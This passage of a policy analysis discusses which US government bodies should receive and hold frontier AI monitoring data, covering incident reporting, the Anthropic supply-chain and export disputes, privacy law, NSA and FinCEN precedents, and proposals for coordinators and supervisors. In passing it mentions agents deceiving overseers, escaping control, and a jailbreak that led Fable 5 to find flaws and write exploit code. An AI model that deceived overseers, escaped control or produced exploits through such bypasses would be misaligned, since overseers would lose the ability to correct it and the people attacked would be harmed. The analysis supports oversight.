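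The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations support the extension, but the Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

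Even a permanent version of the law would leave gaps for frontier AI. The law fits reports of software flaws that a model finds in someone else's product fairly well, but it may not cover a report that an agent deceived its overseers during training, especially if the agent attacked nothing. Ropes & Gray advise companies joining the Treasury's clearinghouse to check that the law covers what they share, and warn that litigants might later subpoena data about vulnerabilities.

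### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Secrecy laws do not help much if the developer fears retaliation. Anthropic had supplied Claude to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, though the law behind the designation did not authorise such a ban.

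Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael is the Pentagon official now responsible for designing how developers report incidents. His memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

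On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, even without a bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. It doubted that the designation had done special harm to Anthropic's reputation, because the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now penalise any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

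On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

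The dispute was about contract terms and public criticism, and nothing in Lin's account of the undisputed facts suggests that test results or incident reports given to government monitors played any part. But the government did use information from its ordinary dealings with Anthropic. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's remark to a software contractor about a military operation. The government's lawyers repeatedly mentioned that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem.

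Amodei had also told the Pentagon that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Monitors need candid assessments like this. But a developer could reasonably worry that an official who wanted to exclude it would find even better grounds in a file of near-miss reports than in a remark to a contractor.

### The export restriction

The Commerce Department's action in June is a closer test, because it concerned a model's safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for general use. Only selected organisations could use Mythos. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

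The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department probably relied on its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Commerce often uses that power for chip sales to China, but had never used it so broadly. Because no other American developer received such an order, some observers speculated that the government was targeting Anthropic.

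The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With their method, Fable identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could do the same. The company had first complained that the government gave it only verbal evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* gives the administration's side.

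On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases.

By Anthropic's account, another company's research triggered the order, not data that Anthropic had handed over. Outsiders cannot rule out other sources without seeing the order. The testing Anthropic had allowed seems to have helped its case, though it did not prevent the order. Quartz (2026) reports that American and British government testers were among those who spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both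 were extraordinarily strong.

The restriction also ended with Anthropic promising to share more. It offered designated agencies expanded early access to important new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and its threat reports before publication. It also offered staff and computing power for government testing. A developer is in a weak position to refuse voluntary requests from a government that can switch off its products, though some of these commitments continued earlier work and Anthropic may have wanted to make the rest anyway.

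### One official who can punish

A single body would spare developers a lot of negotiation. In the ten weeks before the controls ended, Anthropic dealt with the national cyber director's office, the president's science office, Treasury, Commerce and several national security agencies. With one recipient, a developer would negotiate one confidentiality agreement, and fewer people could leak its secrets. If something did leak, the developer would also have a better idea of where it came from.

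Developers risk having the same official control both their data and a serious penalty. Lutnick was close to that position in June, since his department includes both CAISI and the export control bureau. If the single body were under him, he would have their incident reports and training plans too.

Having several agencies involved helped Anthropic in June, when the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed Commerce to restore access. It helped much less in February, when the president gave the order. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models the same day. Within a week, Treasury had cut off access and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency had issued stop-work orders. Sharing data with several agencies can therefore protect a developer from one hostile department, but it gives little protection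 from a hostile president. It also gives more officials the information they might need to start their own disputes.

Developers would be safer if the recipient could not cancel contracts, restrict exports or impose fines, and if the law barred other agencies from using the recipient's data for those purposes. The AI Security and Innovation Act includes a similar restriction for information shared with CAISI. That restriction would probably not have prevented the June order, because Amazon's report did not come through the protected channel. Congress could also limit the penalty itself. A defence bill pending in July would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

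### Do safe harbours protect negligence?

The usual objection to safe harbours like those Kara recommends is that immunity protects negligent companies and makes them less careful. An example with invented figures shows that both the benefit and this harm can be real.

Suppose a developer has had a near miss. A candid report would cost it $15 million in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that outsiders find out, which would cost it $50 million. Hiding the near miss therefore costs $10 million on average, so the developer hides it. Now suppose it could have prevented the near miss for $8 million.

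| Rule | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | What the developer does after a near miss | Would it have paid $8 million to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $15 million | $10 million | Hides it | Yes |
| Safe harbour that cuts the cost of reporting | $5 million | $10 million | Reports it | No |
| Discovery after silence costs $100 million | $15 million | $20 million | Reports it | Yes |

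The safe harbour gets the government its report, but it also makes a near miss cost the developer less than taking precautions against it. A heavier penalty for hiding a near miss avoids this problem as long as outsiders have a reasonable chance of discovering it. If that chance were 2%, discovery would have to cost the developer more than $750 million before reporting became cheaper than hiding. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

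This favours different rules for serious harm and near misses. Outsiders often notice serious harm, so penalties for concealing it can work. They rarely learn of near misses inside a company, and immunity for reporting them may be the only way to hear about many of them. Congress could deny immunity to a developer that skipped a required precaution or repeated a failure it had already reported. It could also protect only the report, so that victims could still sue using other evidence. Similarly, the 2015 information-sharing law protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information, but not from customers who sue over its poor security.

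A safe harbour protects a developer only from the officials it binds. If a developer reports to CAISI, CISA and the NSA, a safe harbour promised by one of them gives little protection unless the other two and the Justice Department honour it. Having a single body would make the promise simpler to write, but it would still take a statute to bind state attorneys general and private plaintiffs.

### What developers ask for

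OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June 2026, would make CAISI the government's primary institution for frontier AI safety. Security and scientific agencies would lend it staff and data, and its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official.

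Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and developers could go ahead without penalty if it missed its deadline. Developers would also share measurements of how far AI was speeding up their own research. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would check those measurements and send CAISI their findings. OpenAI would let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

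In return for these federal duties, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this, since it would face one authority with no power to stop a release instead of several states with different deadlines and penalties. But OpenAI also accepts compulsory tests, annual independent audits, whistleblower protection and enforceable penalties, most of which federal law does not impose now. The blueprint also says testing should draw on many sources of expertise and not depend on "a single institutional gatekeeper".

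The blueprint's duty to report incidents covers only deployed models. It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach a month later, because the model mainly responsible was unreleased. OpenAI's request to California in August suggests that the company has since changed its position on this.

In June, Anthropic received an order that no other developer got. That experience led it to ask for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. It did not say that one agency should run that process. A single body could treat developers equally more easily than several could, but it would need to publish its reasons so that developers could tell whether it was doing so.

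## How does users' privacy limit which body may hold the data?

Developers can agree to hand over their own secrets, but some monitoring data also contains information about the people who use their models. Users take no part in a developer's negotiations with an agency, so they depend on the law to protect their privacy.

One government office could hold most monitoring data without learning anything about individual users. A notice of a training run describes computers and plans, and most test results describe how a model responded to testers. Conversation logs and individual usage records can reveal private information, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. Incident reports vary in whether they identify people. A report that an agent escaped through a software flaw need not name anyone, but a report on the Hugging Face breach might list customers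 whose files the agents reached.

### What American law lets an agency collect

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by any part of government, so it binds a civilian institute as well as the police. For decades it gave little protection to records held by companies. Under the "third-party doctrine", a person who voluntarily gives information to a company can't expect it to stay private from the government. The Supreme Court applied this to bank records in 1976. On a broad reading, the doctrine would also cover what users type to chatbots, since they send it all to a company.

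The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), after investigators obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. It reasoned that the records were unusually revealing and that people need a phone to take part in modern life. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) notes that the Court called its ruling narrow, and that as of May 2026 no federal court appeared to have decided whether the ruling protects chat histories.

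In June the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) to extend *Carpenter* to about two hours of location data that police obtained from Google. The government argued that the suspect had chosen to share his location by turning on a Google service. The majority replied that people don't give up their rights by doing ordinary things with their phones. It compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information.

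Chat logs fit that comparison well, but *Chatrie* did not decide whether the Fourth Amendment protects them. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) think the closer precedent is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court required a warrant for emails stored with a provider. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, reports a panel's warning that a service's design could weaken a user's claim to Fourth Amendment protection. If a conversation passes through several AI agents and outside plug-ins, a court might decide that the user could not reasonably expect it to stay private.

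The Stored Communications Act of 1986 gives users more definite protection. It forbids companies that offer communication services to the public from disclosing the contents of messages, with exceptions such as emergencies and consent (18 U.S.C. §2702). Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the ban covers both prompts and a model's responses. Courts have long treated what people type into a search engine or a web form as the contents of a communication, even though only a computer receives it.

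If Pfefferkorn is right, a developer generally can't volunteer its users' conversations to CAISI, even if the two have an agreement. It could warn officials about a user who seemed about to kill someone, but couldn't send a month of ordinary chats for research unless the users consented. Usage totals probably fall outside the ban because they don't reveal anyone's messages.

The Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. § 2703) lets officials compel disclosure, but it requires a criminal warrant for the contents of messages stored for 180 days or less. It permits weaker procedures for older messages, which the court in *Warshak* held unconstitutional. To get a warrant, investigators must show probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime. An agency that wants to know how millions of people use AI has no crime to investigate, so it can't use warrants for routine monitoring. Congress could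 create a new power, but users or developers would probably challenge it under the Fourth Amendment. These limits are the same whether one agency or several request the logs.

The Privacy Act of 1974 treats sharing within an agency differently from sharing between agencies. It generally bars a federal agency from disclosing records that it files under people's names, unless those people consent or an exception applies. One exception covers officials of the same agency who need a record for their work. Moving several monitoring teams into one agency could therefore remove a legal barrier between them. If that agency were part of a large department, officials elsewhere in the department might also claim a need for the records.

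A developer's consent to share its own test results does not count as consent from its users. Executive Order 12333 adds limits for intelligence services. The NSA generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly meets in secret, to target an American's communications for foreign intelligence.

Foreign users have much less protection. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the Stored Communications Act's definitions also shape Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the NSA has compelled American providers to hand over foreigners' messages. The definition that protects Americans' chats from casual disclosure may therefore also let the NSA obtain foreigners' chats. More than a tenth of the world's population uses OpenAI's services every week, according to Pfefferkorn, so most of those users must live outside the United States. If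 the NSA alone held the monitoring data, foreign governments and customers would have reason to worry, even if the agency promised to keep AI monitoring separate from foreign surveillance.

EU law depends less than US law on which official holds the data. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a specific purpose for collecting personal data, restricts uses incompatible with that purpose, and requires deletion when the data is no longer necessary. The AI Office must follow a similar regulation, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees its compliance. Police work has separate rules, and national security lies largely outside EU law. But a civilian monitoring body in Europe would already face a general restriction on how it uses data, while Congress would need to pass a law to impose one on an American body.

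### The NSA's telephone records

The closest precedent for a government store of ordinary users' records is the NSA's collection of American telephone records. It began under presidential authority soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. From May 2006 the NSA relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, and the surveillance court renewed its permission about every ninety days. Certain telephone companies had to send the agency nearly all their call records every day. The records included the two numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them in a central database for five years.

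Before an analyst could search this database, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that a telephone number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the numbers in contact with that number, the numbers in contact with those, and a third round of contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a search would reach 100 numbers in the first round, 10,000 in the second and a million in the third.

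In late 2012 the court approved an automated version of the search. The database periodically searched for every approved number and put the results in a "corporate store", which analysts could search without a new finding of suspicion. The rule strictly limited which numbers could start a search, but it still gave analysts fairly free access to the records of a great many people whom nobody suspected.

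Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. Members of Congress and President Obama asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, to review it. PCLOB (2014) concluded that the programme had no adequate basis in section 215, which let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation. The section did not authorise the NSA to collect anything, and the NSA was collecting the whole country's records before any investigation existed. The board also found that the programme violated the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes the Stored Communications Act.

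The board's chairman reported the results to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). Officials had hoped to piece together terrorist networks faster and more completely than they could by other means. But the board, which had access to classified evidence, could not identify any threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Most of its other leads duplicated the FBI's work. It could also show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which helped officials decide where to send investigators.

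Medine said that the board had found no sign of deliberate abuse and attributed the NSA's breaches of the rules mainly to the programme's size and complexity. Three of the five members still wanted to end the programme. They thought that calling records could reveal intimate details of a person's life, and that people might avoid lawful contact with journalists or campaign groups if they knew the government had a list of their calls. The board thought detailed rules on access could not fully remedy these harms.

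A month earlier, the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), had instead proposed moving the records to telephone companies or a private third party and requiring officials to get a court order for access. Lawfare observed that this would keep the programme's core function, since the government could still search the records. The Conversation's *White House stalls as report condemns NSA surveillance* compared the plan to the EU's Data Retention Directive, which made telephone companies keep customers' records for possible use by the authorities. The EU's highest court struck down the directive in April 2014.

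The privacy board was more cautious than the review group. It wanted officials to request records from the companies under existing laws, and advised against making the companies keep records longer for the government's benefit. The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 largely followed this approach. It ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies, which had no new duty to keep them. With the court's approval, the NSA could request records connected to a particular target, up to two steps of contact away instead of three.

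The new programme still reached many people. POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* reports 11 new targets in 2018 and says the NSA collected records on 19,372,544 telephone numbers between late May and the end of that year. That would be nearly 1.8 million numbers per new target, although some of the records may have come from earlier orders. A single order under the old programme could cover more than 100 million people.

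The replacement was also expensive and produced little. In February 2020, PCLOB reported that it had cost over $100 million in three years. The board counted fifteen intelligence reports from the programme. Only two gave the FBI new information, and one of those led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The companies had designed their records for their own business, and some sent data that the NSA had no right to receive. In 2018 the agency deleted everything it had collected under the new system, but the errors recurred. It stopped using the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

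Leaving the call records with the companies was better for privacy, because the government no longer held everyone's records. But it didn't make the records useful, and the move to several private databases may have added errors. Neither arrangement's problems came from the number of agencies involved. If Congress had responded to the privacy complaint by giving copies to four agencies, more officials could have searched the same people's records.

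A store of chat logs threatens privacy more than a store of telephone records, because chat logs include the conversation itself. On the other hand, a government monitoring AI wants to know what models do and how people in general use them, so it rarely needs to know who a user is. The NSA, by contrast, used telephone records to look for particular suspects.

Keeping data with companies also protects users only while the companies can delete it. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski. The court later narrowed the order, but chats OpenAI had already preserved remained available for the lawsuit. A monitoring law that made developers keep every conversation in case officials needed it would create much the same risk, even if no agency held a copy.

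### How data spreads to other uses

Google collected location histories so its users could look up where they had been and get updates about their commutes. Police realised the same database could show who had been near a crime. Google received its first warrant for such a search in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the histories onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants.

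Investigators have begun to use chatbot records in a similar way. In 2025, federal agents knew a suspect in a child exploitation case only by an online name. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and prosecutors obtained a warrant for OpenAI to identify the account behind that harmless prompt. The agents had a good reason to look, but the case shows that conversations can be used to find people, which is not why users typed them or OpenAI stored them.

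Data can spread more easily once it is inside government. President Trump's Executive Order 14243, of 20 March 2025, aimed to eliminate "information silos". To help find waste, fraud and abuse, it told agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, as far as the law allows. Agency heads had thirty days to rescind or change any guidance that prevented agencies from sharing such records.

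The efficiency case for the order is strong. An agency that pays pensions can stop sending money to dead people if it gets death records promptly, and a family applying for several benefits could fill in one form instead of five. The federal audit office estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the government $233 billion to $521 billion a year. Officials can't detect someone claiming the same benefit twice if each agency sees only one claim. The argument for comparing AI incident reports is much the same.

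Sharing data between agencies is dangerous because people gave the information for a different reason. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed that immigration officials could ask the tax service for the addresses of people they wanted to deport. Officials relied on an exception in tax law for criminal investigations, not on the March order, and lawsuits followed. The agreement gave immigrants who had filed tax returns to comply with the law a reason to stop filing. If users thought an AI agency might pass their chats to immigration officers, some would stop asking for legal or medical help.

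The order's main access requirement covers unclassified records, so usage data held by a civilian institute may be more exposed than data the NSA has classified. But classification is a poor privacy safeguard because it also prevents users from learning what the government has. A limit on how the data may be used would be better placed in a statute than in agency guidance, because the order tells agencies to remove guidance that obstructs sharing but doesn't override statutes.

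Even if a statute limits how a body may use personal data, Congress can change it later. Census law allows the Census Bureau to use people's answers only for statistics, which made the bureau one of the more trusted holders of personal data in government. Congress suspended that protection in 1942, and the bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Users are fully protected against such a change only if the body does not hold their names.

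### Counting uses without collecting conversations

Governments can learn much of what they need from totals. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) list data that officials could request about models already in use. They argue that tests before release can't predict all of a model's effects, because the harm depends on how people use it. If one model screened job applications for many employers, for example, officials could learn from usage data that its bias was affecting applicants across an industry.

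| Data that officials could request | Would totals be enough? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of use | Yes | Too coarse to explain much |
| Use by industry or region | Yes, if the groups are large | Shows rivals where there are gaps in the market |
| Time that a service is unavailable | Yes | Companies already have reason to keep it low |
| Purpose, such as therapy or screening CVs | Yes, after the company classifies requests | Commercially sensitive |
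| Models' use of tools such as web browsers | Yes | May reveal proprietary methods |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Yes | Companies may look less hard for misuse; attackers learn from the figures |
| Incident reports | Only for trends | Costly, and hard to define |
| Chat logs, with names removed and users' consent | No | Serious privacy risk; people who consent may be untypical |

Stein and colleagues consider chat logs the most sensitive item and say most of the others are aggregated or contain no personal information. They cite Britain's Office for National Statistics, which regularly receives aggregated data from payment companies and can also compel businesses to answer surveys. A statistics office might suit AI usage figures because it knows how to publish totals safely and has no power to punish the people its data covers.

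Developers are not always the companies best placed to supply usage figures. A firm that builds an app on someone else's model usually knows more about what its customers are doing, while the company that runs the model on its servers can count total use. If people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, there may be no company to ask, and a government would have to rely on surveys or accept a gap in the data.

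Totals can still expose someone if the groups are small. Suppose one table shows that 12 people at a firm asked a chatbot about treatment for addiction, and another shows 11 for the same firm without its chief executive. Anyone who compares the tables can tell that the chief executive asked. Statistics offices deal with this by withholding small numbers or adding slight random errors to the figures, and an AI agency could do the same.

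Removing names from chat logs is much less reliable, because people describe themselves in what they write. The Sherlock Holmes prompt was distinctive enough to identify one user through a warrant. Someone who knew that prompt could search supposedly anonymous logs for it and read the rest of the conversation. For research that needs real chats, Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate them.

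The government also has to trust the companies' counts. A developer that classifies its own users' requests could undercount dangerous ones, and officials who see only the totals would not know. Officials could check the counts without a government database of conversations, either by sending inspectors to review a sample at the company or by using technical methods that let them query the data without copying it.

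### Should privacy rule out a single body?

Privacy is a strong argument against a central store of conversations or individual usage records, whichever body runs it, but a weak argument against giving one body the rest of the monitoring data. A single office could receive every training-run notice, test result and usage total, along with incident reports that developers had stripped of users' details, without raising the problem that ended the NSA's programme.

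Only a few investigations need identifiable records, and the developer could keep those records until officials obtained a warrant, users consented or an emergency justified disclosure. One recipient would be easier to audit than several, because an inspector would have only one search log to check. Several recipients would protect users better than one only if each received different data and the law stopped them from combining it.

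For users' privacy, a body's other powers matter more than how many bodies hold the data. A technical institute or statistics office has few uses for a user's name, while the police, immigration officers and intelligence services have many. If one of those agencies had to be the main recipient for another reason, such as the NSA's skill at judging hacking tests, Congress could limit it to data about models and send usage figures to a different body.

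## Can one body collect the data while several use it?

Congress could send different data to different bodies, or it could divide the work by task, with one body controlling how the data comes in and several agencies using it. A single entry point passes each report on and keeps almost nothing. A central database keeps the reports and lets approved officials search them. A coordinator reads each warning and sends it to the agency that can act. With inspection, most of the data stays with the developer, and officials or licensed assessors go there to read it.

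### A single entry point

A developer would fill in one form on one website, which would send it to the relevant agencies based on the answers. If an AI agent had broken into another company's computers, CISA would receive a copy. If the agent had acted without instructions, CAISI and the NSA would receive copies. The office running the website would need to keep only a receipt showing the date and the recipients, so a thief who broke in would find little.

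In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an entry point of this kind for cyber incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it, and a company could use it to meet its reporting duties under several laws at once. CIRCIA is meant to achieve much the same result by requiring US agencies to share cyber reports with each other.

This saves developers work but does little for analysis, because each agency still has its own set of reports and nobody has to compare them. The form also has to sort reports correctly. If three agencies need a report and the form has an independent 90% chance of including each of them, all three will receive it only about 73% of the time (0.9³). Sending every report to all three avoids the problem but creates three full copies to protect. The form would probably sort reports better if it asked developers for facts, such as whose computers the agent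 reached, instead of asking them to choose between "cyber incident" and "control incident".

### A central database

The US Treasury has run a central database of sensitive reports from companies for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks and other financial firms must tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. FinCEN can fine firms that break the rules, but it leaves most criminal investigations to other agencies.

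Financial firms filed 4.7 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2024 financial year, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). They also filed 20.5 million currency transaction reports, which the law generally requires for cash transactions above $10,000 even when nothing looks suspicious. Suspicious-activity reports rose to 4.8 million the next year, according to OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*.

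Hundreds of federal, state and local agencies can search the reports, including police forces, prosecutors and bank regulators. FinCEN counted more than 2.3 million searches through its search tool in the 2024 financial year, while its analysts supplied nearly 400 intelligence reports to law enforcement and other customers, so most of the use happens outside the body that collects the data. The tax service's criminal investigators checked 94% of their cases against the database in the 2025 financial year and ran more than 3.9 million searches, according to the IRS (2026). That is more searches than FinCEN counted through its tool the year before, perhaps because some large agencies download the reports in bulk and search their own copies.

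The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has looked at whether this reporting is useful. For a 2020 report, it surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. It estimated that 72% of them had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new suspects or expand an existing case. But many local police forces had no direct access, and FinCEN had no written policy for encouraging them to use the reports. In 2022, GAO found that the Justice Department's first annual account of how agencies used the reports lacked statistics that Congress had asked for. In December 2024, it found that law enforcement had accessed only about 5% of the currency transaction reports filed over the previous decade.

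A low share may not be a failure, because nobody knows in advance which cash deposit will matter. FinCEN's database works well for an investigator who starts with a name or an account number. An AI analyst looking for a flaw common to several incidents has no such exact search term, so an AI database would depend much more on shared terminology and automatic matching. FinCEN does some similar work when it publishes analyses of trends in the reports, which it says describe patterns of threats to the financial system (FinCEN, 2026).

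Banks can also share their suspicions with each other under section 314(b) of the Patriot Act, which protects them from being sued for doing so. More than 6,100 institutions had registered by the 2024 financial year, but they mentioned this sharing in only 48,223 suspicious-activity reports, about 1% of the total. Some banks may share without mentioning it. Still, AI developers may also share little even if a law lets them, because they compete for the same researchers and customers.

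The worst known leak from the database came from an insider. In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, a series based on more than 2,100 suspicious-activity reports. The reports covered over $2 trillion in transactions and showed that large banks had kept moving money for clients they had reported. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, had already pleaded guilty to conspiring to leak such reports to a BuzzFeed journalist. She had photographed them and sent the pictures through an encrypted app. A judge later sentenced her to six months in prison.

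The journalists calculated that the leaked files were less than 0.02% of the reports firms had filed between 2011 and 2017. An AI database would be far smaller, so one insider could take most of it. The leak also did some good, because the public learned that officials had received warnings and that the suspicious payments had continued. To reduce such leaks, a government could give staff a lawful way to tell legislators or an inspector that nobody is acting on the reports.

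### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

A coordinator acts without waiting for an investigator to search. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety*, written while Biden's reporting order was in force, describes how one might work. The proposed system covers dangerous AI capabilities, such as a new skill at hacking or weapons design, and is meant to give officials time to prepare before the public or an attacker learns of them.

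The proposal has three roles. Finders are the people who discover a capability, including developers' staff, government testers and independent researchers. The coordinator collects their reports, decides which are urgent and sends them on. Defenders are the agencies and companies that can respond to the threat.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can discover and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems without help. It tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in older systems, then arranges for the developer and infrastructure companies to use the model to find and patch those flaws. Something similar happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, but no coordinator existed and the treasury secretary called in the heads of the banks himself.

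Different agencies would lead working groups on chemical weapons, biological weapons, hacking, nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation, and models that escape control. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency would be a suitable leader for the nuclear group, for example. CAISI would handle anything that didn't fit one of the groups until a better place for it was found. A threat that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

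The coordinator would start with $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Most would come from five to ten companies. That is far fewer reports than FinCEN receives, and staff could read every one. The workload might stay manageable even if the coordinator also took incident reports. If ten developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, about as many as California alleges at OpenAI alone, the coordinator would receive 800 incident reports a year.

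The Federation of American Scientists wanted to put the coordinator in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, mainly because developers already had to report to the bureau. The federation warned that a new administration might cancel that requirement, and Trump did so in January 2025. The bureau also runs the export controls that the department used against Anthropic in June 2026, so a developer might now hesitate to volunteer information about a dangerous capability. The proposal also considered CAISI, which companies might fear less because its parent agency, NIST, is not a regulator, and CISA, which has more experience of sharing warnings. If no government office were suitable, the coordinator could sit in an organisation such as MITRE, which runs research centres for the government.

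The main weakness is that the coordinator might misclassify a warning, and an agency that never receives it cannot object. For instance, a model that helps a laboratory robot make a toxin might concern the chemical, biological and hacking groups, but a hurried official might tell only one of them. The coordinator could reduce this risk by sending every working group a short list of all new reports, without the sensitive details, so that any group could ask for more.

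### Inspectors on the premises

Inspection avoids most of the storage problem. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes that governments supervise AI companies much as they supervise banks. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at every level and examine new products before launch. They can also choose how to respond, from informal advice to formal penalties. Under Wills's proposal, the law would forbid a company to train a model above some threshold of computing power unless it accepted supervision.

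Supervisors would still receive regular reports, but they could read much of the detail at the company without taking a copy. They could also learn about models that a developer uses only internally. At first they might just pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release or revoke a licence.

Wills acknowledges that supervisors may defer too much to companies that know more and pay much better, or use their discretion arbitrarily. The supervisors' remit may also grow, and thieves may target them for the information they can access. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the stakes justify giving officials so much discretion. It argues that frontier AI meets both conditions.

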